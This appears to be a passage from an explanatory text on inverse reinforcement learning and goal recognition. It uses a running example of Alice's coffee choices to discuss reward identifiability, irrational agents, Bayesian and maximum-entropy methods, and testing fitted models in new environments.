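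Researchers often deal with the ambiguity by adding a rule that selects one of the possible reward functions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, an extra equation that the rewards must satisfy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes priors that favour rewards with a simple structure, such as being mostly zero. The selected reward function is correct only if the rule is true of the actor. In Alice's kitchen, we could require pressing an orange to have the same reward whether or not there are ground beans. This would select the Alice who wants coffee over the one who enjoys grinding. The rule is sensible, but it comes from our experience of people and oranges, and we cannot confirm it from the record of her mornings.

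Observing an agent in a second environment can reveal more about its rewards than any amount of data from the first. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies based on the same rewards, but with different discount factors or transition probabilities, usually determine the rewards up to a constant. Watching Alice with both grinders would distinguish the two Alices in the table. The constant doesn't matter in a problem that never ends, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change her choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that observing experts' policies alone can never determine this constant.

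The environments have to differ in a way that helps identify the rewards. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains in terms of shaping why some pairs fail to do this. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second would change the rewards identically, whether the rewards include that change cannot be determined from the two policies. A second kitchen with the same grinder and a different colour of paint adds no information. Cao and colleagues warn that a pair of environments that only just meets the condition is also a problem in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

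These theorems apply to an agent who knows the transition probabilities. If the method were applied to doubtful Alice, with the near café correctly recorded as open, it would attribute her long walks to a liking for the far café. It would probably assign her the same rewards as fussy Alice.

### Preferences or irrationality

Errors of reasoning cause a deeper version of the same problem. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer could work out what she wants. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed policy. Alice's behaviour, for example, fits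 each of these pairs:

| Name | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing matters to her | Does whatever Alice does, for no reason |
| Greedy | 1 for doing what Alice does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing what Alice does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Mirror image | The opposite of her real preferences | The opposite of her real way of planning |

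All four pairs predict the same actions as the true pair, whether or not there is a sign on the café door, so observing the agent in a second environment does not help identify which pair is true.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify the true pair of planner and rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A short program can turn any correct pair into the policy by applying the planner to the rewards, and other short programs can turn the policy into the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs. These three are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest correct pair. The mirror image only adds two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as long.

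The last step is Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture that the true pair is longer than the simplest ones. The true pair has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a shopper would have to include such details. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and in the same person from one occasion to another.

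The conjecture is the easiest part to attack. A good description of a person's wants and biases is long, but so is a description of everything she would do. The shortest way to describe her actions might be to write down her wants and biases and calculate the actions from them. In that case the indifferent and greedy pairs, which contain the whole policy, would be slightly longer than the true pair, and simplicity would favour the true pair. The counter-argument is that the true pair also contains information about which choices are mistakes, which should make it longer unless there is a simple way to derive that information from the policy. Nobody has found one, but this is only weak evidence that none exists.

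Another reply is that the argument would also undermine physics. A physicist could describe the universe with a single law that lists every event, yet a preference for simplicity has served physics well. But physicists can often test rival laws with a new experiment, while the pairs in the table make the same predictions for every experiment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, observes that when two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use. It does matter to somebody trying to help Alice, because a robot that used the mirror image would try to bring her the coffee she likes least.

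Simplicity alone also can't reliably distinguish a description of the agent from its mirror image. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of program, a description ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable, so even two extra minus signs might make one description much less probable than the other. But which description needs the minus signs depends on the programming language.

Asking Alice what she wants gives us evidence only if we assume that she knows and is telling the truth, and her policy doesn't establish either. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative. They accept that people constantly judge one another's preferences and often agree, and conclude that people must share some of these assumptions.

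Inverse planning recognisers that require β to be positive already assume that the actor tends to choose what she prefers. This excludes her mirror image, an actor with the opposite preferences who tends to choose what she likes least. In a single choice, the mirror image reverses the signs of both β and the rewards, which leaves β × Q unchanged, so the choice itself can't distinguish the two. Excluding the mirror image by assumption is reasonable in most cases, but it doesn't establish which of Alice's remaining oddities are mistakes and which are tastes.

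### Could a recogniser infer the whole model?

Evans and colleagues applied Bayes' rule directly to θ, all the numbers that describe an actor. A recogniser that did the same would return a probability for each complete model of Alice, and her goal would follow from the most probable models. This is the best argument against separating recognition from modelling, and its mathematics is correct.

To infer θ, however, the designer has to decide which parameters exist and what values they may take, which a goal recogniser does not require. Leaving out the true setting causes the same trouble as leaving the true goal off a list of goals. Albrecht and Stone note that methods for choosing among known types of agent can then make wrong predictions, and that the omission cannot be detected from the probabilities these methods assign to the types.

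The designer also needs a prior over all these settings. When the data can't separate two settings, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Suppose Alice would have the same choice probabilities whether she was fussy or doubtful, and the designer starts out 80% sure that she is fussy. After a year of ordinary mornings, the recogniser will still assign an 80% probability to her being fussy. It will return a complete set of numbers for Alice, but this one will just be the designer's initial estimate.

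Modelling the agent can also take far more computation than recognising its goal. To recognise one of three goals, an inverse planner solves three MDPs. If there are also five parameters with ten possible values each, there are 100,000 parameter settings, and the planner must solve an MDP for each. According to Rawat and Rust, each pass of the standard algorithm can take a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 1,000 states and four actions, that is about four million steps per pass, and an MDP may need many passes, especially if γ is close to 1. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features that describe the world. Approximate methods avoid much of this work, but they can introduce errors into the Q-values that the likelihood depends on.

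Finally, the observations have to contain the information. Write F for the value of the far café, N for the value of the near one, and p for Alice's probability that the near one is open. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log-odds that she goes to the far café are

β × (γ⁶ × F − γ² × p × N)

However many ordinary mornings the recogniser observes, it can learn only this one quantity, which depends on five unknowns. If Alice moves house a few times and the distances change, it can work out γ, β × F and β × p × N. It still cannot separate p from N, because they always appear multiplied together. Wherever she lives, her choices look the same whether she thinks the near café is usually shut or finds its coffee mediocre. The sign separates p from N because it sets p to 1 without changing N. After that, only the scale of the rewards is undetermined, since β always appears multiplied by F or N.

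So an observer who sees the right mornings can infer the whole model up to that scale, if the café example describes her correctly. Rawat and Rust also describe work with Google Maps that used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Plan recognition does not automatically produce such a model, because a recogniser can identify the right goal without any of the model's components.

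### When a goal is enough

Often the recogniser doesn't need the rest of the model. A robot ordering Alice's coffee in advance only needs to know which café she is walking to, and that is the same whether she is fussy or doubtful. The goal is enough whenever the recogniser's best action is the same under every model that fits her behaviour.

The robot can sometimes act sensibly even though the models disagree. Suppose it can tell Alice that the near café is open, but the interruption would reduce her utility by 0.5. The message is worth nothing to fussy Alice and 8.1 − 5.3 = 2.8 to doubtful Alice. If the two are equally likely, telling her has an expected benefit of 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot should tell her without first finding out which she is. A developer deciding whether to open another café next to her door has more at stake. If the new café is only as good as the near one, doubtful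 Alice would become a regular as soon as she saw that it was reliably open, but fussy Alice would usually walk past it.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions may fit even an unlimited amount of data, and that which ones fit depends on the kind of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use.

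*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies similar reasoning to games, where a player's best move depends on what the others do. Observing a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover a player's exact rewards. The paper's goal is therefore to recover rewards that lead to approximately the same best responses as the true ones. Such rewards are enough for someone who only has to play against Alice, but predicting how she would behave in a different game, or working out what would make her better off, requires knowing more of θ and finding observations that reveal it.

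## Estimating the missing parameters

The easiest part of θ to estimate is β, provided we know everything else. Return to the office corridor, where each step costs Alice 1, and suppose we know that she wants the kitchen. We watch 100 of her steps, and 88 of them take her towards it. A step away from the kitchen leaves her two steps worse off than a step towards it, so under the Boltzmann choice rule the log-odds of a step towards it are 2β. The value of β that makes her record most probable is

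β = ½ × ln(88/12) ≈ 1.0

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one set of 100 steps to another, is ½ × √(1/88 + 1/12), or about 0.15. Halving it would take about 400 steps in total. If all 100 steps had been towards the kitchen, the formula would give an infinite β, and we could conclude only that β is probably above about 1.7.

This estimate assumes that each step costs Alice 1. If each step costs her 2, the same record gives a β of 0.5. The estimate also depends on how we define the Q-values. If they allow for her future mistakes, as in Baker and colleagues' 2005 model, 88 steps out of 100 in a very long corridor give a β of about 0.76. A researcher who takes β from another study therefore has to use that study's costs and definition of the Q-values too.

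### Estimating rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes β and estimates the rewards instead. Suppose we know everything about Alice's original kitchen except how much coffee is worth to her. Juice has a net value of 6, and the grinder works nine times in ten. Over ten mornings, she starts by grinding beans on seven and by pressing an orange on three. If β is 1 and we start with three equally likely values for coffee, Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities in the last column.

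| Value of coffee | Q-value of grinding | Chance that she starts by grinding | Probability of this value after ten mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.21 | 31% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 6.91 | 71% | 89.7% |
| 12 | 8.69 | 94% | 6.5% |

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir estimate the rewards of every state at once. They calculate the likelihood of the observed actions with the Boltzmann choice rule, using the Q-values that each candidate set of rewards implies. They treat β as given and assume that the actor follows a fixed policy and isn't exploring.

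With hundreds of states, nobody can list every combination of rewards, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their program starts with a random set of rewards and finds the best policy for it. It then proposes a small change to them. If the change makes some other action better than the policy's choice, the program updates the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the new best policy resembles the old one. The program always accepts a change that makes the rewards more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. After many rounds, it has visited each set of rewards roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and it uses the average of the samples as its estimate.

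The prior can express what we know about the problem. A Laplace prior suits a world where most states have almost no reward, and a prior with peaks at both ends suits a world with a few valuable goals. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that when the actor's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm gives the same answer as picking the most probable rewards under a Laplace prior. Ng and Russell's method therefore favoured sparse rewards, although they did not present it as Bayesian.

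In their proof that their sampler is fast, Ramachandran and Amir drop the constant that makes the action probabilities add up to 1. A program that also dropped it would favour rewards that are high everywhere. GRAQL's sum of Q-values has a related flaw.

They tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated actors with known rewards. Some actors learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both kinds, the estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's were, and policies based on them lost less value. The estimates may still have been some way off, however.

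### Learning what drivers dislike

A separate reward for every state is no use on a road the actor has never driven. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each type of road and turn a weight, so that the same few numbers apply to any street. They count how many miles of each road type and how many turns of each type a route contains. A route's reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its weight, and

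P(route) ∝ exp(reward of route)

This is the most random distribution over routes that has the same average counts as the recorded trips, hence the name "maximum entropy". To find the weights, the program starts with a guess and calculates the average counts it predicts. The gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight, is the observed count minus the predicted one. If drivers average two hard left turns per trip and the current weights predict five, the gradient for hard left turns is −3, so the program lowers that weight and tries again. It stops when the averages match. On a map where every action has a certain outcome, the search can't get stuck on weights that are only locally best. When outcomes are uncertain, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

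Their rule differs from the one that Ramachandran and Amir use. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. The first branches off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they separate. Under Ziebart and colleagues' rule, each route has a probability of 1/3. A rule that compares Q-values at each junction gives the first route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because the two directions at the first junction look equally good. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a flaw because they think routes with equal rewards should be equally likely. But their rule depends on how many routes the map shows. If a traffic island that makes no important difference to drivers splits the first route in two, the probability of taking that direction rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

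Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They fitted 22 weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
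| Maximum-margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Q-values at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model also assigned the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability, on average, that the Q-value model did. The drivers' true weights are unknown, so this experiment tests how well the model predicts routes, not whether it recovers the weights. The weights describe the 25 drivers collectively, so a driver who hates motorways and one who loves them would together appear indifferent.

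Once its weights have been learned from people, the same model can infer a destination from the first part of a trip, which makes it a goal recogniser. Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning overlap because both invert a model of a planning actor in the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning usually estimates continuous rewards, while inverse planning usually chooses among structured possibilities such as goals, subgoals or beliefs. If we restricted Ramachandran and Amir's method to three possible sets of rewards, each with a prize in a different square, it would become inverse planning with three goals.

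### Actors with biases and false beliefs

Both reward methods treat departures from the best action as random. Evans and colleagues object that many departures are systematic. Someone who smokes every day but wishes she could stop goes against her wishes in the same direction each time. A model that allows only for random mistakes will assign her a preference for smoking, though it may still predict her behaviour well.

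Hyperbolic discounting is one source of such departures. It divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose k is 1, a salad is worth 10 to Alice, a cake is worth 6, and the shortest route to the salad passes the cake shop two steps before the end. Ten steps before the cake shop, the cake is worth 6/11 = 0.55 and the salad 10/13 = 0.77, so she sets out for the salad. At the shop door, the cake is worth 6 and the salad only 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because each step she walks raises both values in the same proportion.

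Evans and colleagues' model includes naive agents, who don't foresee the reversal, and sophisticated ones, who take a longer route to avoid temptation. In one experiment, the researchers showed 50 people three trips by the same agent, two to a doughnut shop and one to a vegetarian café. On the café trip, the agent took a detour that avoided another doughnut shop. Their model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that it preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

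Of the 50 people, 27 (54%) thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to show that observers generally agree with the model. An experiment with 120 people gives better support. After seeing the agent choose the café twice, they saw the agent either give in to temptation or take a detour to avoid it, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. None of the experiments tested whether the method could recover parameters that the researchers had set themselves.

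*Inverse Rational Control* reports a test of this kind. Its simulated agent looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable clue about whether it contains food. Finding food adds 1 to the agent's reward, opening a box subtracts 0.3 and each move subtracts 0.2. The agent plans well but has false beliefs about the boxes. In the first box, for example, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the agent believes the figures are 0.20 and 0.10.

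The recogniser is given a model of the task and a record of the agent's actions and the coloured lights over 5,000 steps. From these it has to estimate the agent's costs and its beliefs about the boxes. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess at these numbers, works out what the agent probably believed at each step, adjusts the numbers to make the agent's actions more probable, and repeats. It can settle on a good answer that isn't the best one.

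The estimates came close to the true parameters, and the inferred beliefs correlated strongly with the agent's real ones. The remaining errors partly offset each other. For example, an agent that expects food more often will open the boxes more often, unless the penalty for opening them is also higher. A simulated agent with the estimated parameters divided its time between the boxes and chose each action about as often as the original did. That agreement is weak evidence about any single parameter, since offsetting errors would produce it too.

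This method requires the experimenter to know what the agent senses, which is rarely the case. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by averaging over sensations the agent might have had. In the paper's task, a "firefly" flashes on the ground, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop, judging its own movement only from the texture passing beneath it.

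Kwon and colleagues also avoided solving a new planning problem for every θ, by training a single neural network that takes θ and the agent's current belief as inputs. They gave it a new random θ in each training episode. The trained network supplies a policy for any θ in the family, and a search can adjust θ until that policy best explains the recorded behaviour. In a test on simulated agents, the estimates closely matched the true values of all the parameters. But those agents came from the same family of models that the method searches, so the test can't show how well it would work on an animal that plans in some other way.

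Neuroscientists want these estimates for real brains. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) proposes using inverse rational control to interpret an animal's behaviour together with its neural activity. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* describes a related method for people who follow a moving target with a cursor. Its parameters include how uncertain a person is about the target's position, how strongly she avoids effort, how variable her movements are and how her idea of the task differs from the actual task.

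### Observations that separate the parameters

Our estimate of what coffee is worth to Alice depended on assuming that β was 1. If she grinds beans on seven mornings in ten, the best estimate is 9.9 when β is 1 and 10.9 when β is 0.5. Both pairs of numbers fit those mornings exactly, so watching more of them would not tell us which pair is right. If all the glasses are dirty, and washing one adds 3 units of effort to making juice, Alice would grind beans 98% of the time with a β of 1 and 91% of the time with a β of 0.5. A hundred such mornings would probably be enough to tell the two apart. This works because we know how much effort washing a glass adds, so we can estimate β from how much that effort changes her choices.

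If the extra effort were 30 units instead of 3, both Alices would make coffee every morning and we would learn nothing. The most useful change is one for which the remaining candidates predict different behaviour. The 2026 work on identifying informative environments approaches this problem with Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty.

Varying the starting state can also fill in missing parts of Alice's policy. If she always begins with whole beans, we may rarely see what she does when there are ground beans left over and the milk has run out. Starting her there would show us, but it can't tell us whether she likes coffee or enjoys the grinding.

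*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes representational ambiguities, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ones, which persist only because the observer has seen too few environments. It argues that the representational ones are in some ways superficial. An observer who can choose the environments can eliminate the experimental ones, and in one of the settings the paper studies, a small number of environments is enough. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), says that most earlier methods learned from a single fixed environment and aimed to imitate behaviour there, whereas it aims to generalise to new tasks. It adds that the ambiguity remains even when a person works with a machine and can actively show it what she wants, if they share only one task.

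Asking people about their beliefs is sometimes easier than inferring them from behaviour. On ordinary mornings, the Alice who prefers the far café and the Alice who thinks the near one is probably shut behave almost identically. Suppose that, if we asked about the near café, the Alice who doubts it is open would say "it's usually shut" 80% of the time, and the Alice who prefers the far café would say so 10% of the time. If the two are equally likely beforehand, that answer raises the probability that she is doubtful from 50% to 89%. The 80% and 10% are assumptions about how people answer questions, so a model that uses reports also needs parameters for guesses, rounding and answers meant to please the questioner.

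### When the model of the actor is wrong

Some mistaken assumptions do little harm. Ramachandran and Amir's method assumes that the actor plans as well as possible, but it still improved on the older method when their simulated actors did not. In the taxi experiment, changing the rule for how drivers depart from the best route changed the average match by only 1.5 percentage points. Both of these assumptions concern the noise in a person's choices, whereas a mistake about what the person knows can push every estimate in the same direction.

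For example, Alice moves to a new street with one café two steps from her door and another six steps away, but she only knows about the far one. She values the coffee at both equally, at 10. She goes to the far café for 30 mornings, then discovers the near one and goes there for the next ten. Suppose a model assumes that she always knew about both cafés, with γ at 0.9 and β at 1. If the value of the near café's coffee is fixed at 10, the model will estimate the far café's at 17.3 to fit the three quarters of mornings she went there. It will also predict that she will go to the far café on 75% of future mornings, although she has stopped going there.

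We could discard the first 30 mornings only if we knew when she had finished learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. It considers two kinds of learner. One is "no-regret", which roughly means that her average loss compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero over time. The other gradually approaches the Boltzmann policy for her true rewards. For each kind, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the rewards or shows that no guarantee is possible. A no-regret learner can still choose badly on any particular morning, so an observer can infer little about what she wants from a single action.

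This work replaces a fixed assumption about the actor with a broader one, as does the 2025 method that infers an actor's memory limit. In this work, the observer must still specify how learning proceeds.

### Agents and devices

A more basic mistake is to fit rewards and beliefs to something that doesn't plan at all. Any record of behaviour will give some estimate of β and some rewards, even that of a vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes using Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of the behaviour. Either it comes from an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, or from a device, which has a table of responses such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each explanation a probability of 50%.

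Their test uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. One explanation treats the triangle as an agent that wants one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The other treats it as a device that responds only to its last move and to whatever is in the square ahead. The device has 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 10¹⁴ possible tables of responses. The scores in the table below are the negative logarithm of the path's probability under each explanation. A lower score is better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

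| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent explanation fits the inefficient path well, because reaching the balloon was difficult. The path with a change of goal scored 30.3 when agents could switch goals. When Orseau and colleagues required the agent to keep the same goal, the score rose to 92.1 and the device explanation fit better. Whether this path looks mechanical or purposeful therefore depends on which agents the observer allows for. The random path came out as a device with a probability of 92%, although neither explanation fits it well, because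 the comparison only shows which of the two fits better.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, for which "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple descriptions. They also note that a program can react without planning and still be easier to describe as an agent. For example, one of the neural networks in AlphaGo can play the board game Go at a high level without searching ahead. Describing it as a device means listing a vast number of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

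### Predicting behaviour somewhere new

People sometimes act out of habit rather than to reach a goal. Alice may turn right out of the lift every morning because she wants coffee from the kitchen, or just out of habit. If the company moves the kitchen to the left and tells her so, the first explanation predicts that she will turn left, and the second that she will still turn right.

We should test a fitted model of an actor by estimating θ in some environments, fixing it, and calculating the policy it implies in an environment we didn't use for fitting. We then compare the probability this policy gives to what the actor did there with the probabilities from simpler models, such as a habit or a goal with standard costs. The new environment must change something that the parameters are supposed to explain. Testing the model on a random selection of ordinary mornings held back from the fitting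 would show only whether we had estimated Alice's routine accurately.

Suppose the two earlier versions of Alice, with β at 1 and at 0.5, fit her choices equally well on mornings when the glasses were clean. We then watch 50 mornings when the glasses are dirty, and she makes coffee on 46 of them. The version with β at 0.5 predicted about 46 and the other predicted 49, and the record is about 12 times as probable under the first. If she had made coffee on only 35 mornings, as she did when the glasses were clean, both versions would have predicted badly. A model in which she makes coffee seven times in ten out of habit would have done better than either, and we would have reason to doubt that she weighs the effort at all.

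The taxi experiment tests this only partly. Its test trips were new, and many had new destinations, but they used the same road network as the trips that set the weights. A stricter test would fit the weights on one side of Pittsburgh and predict routes on the other, which has the same types of roads and turns but streets that were not in the training data.
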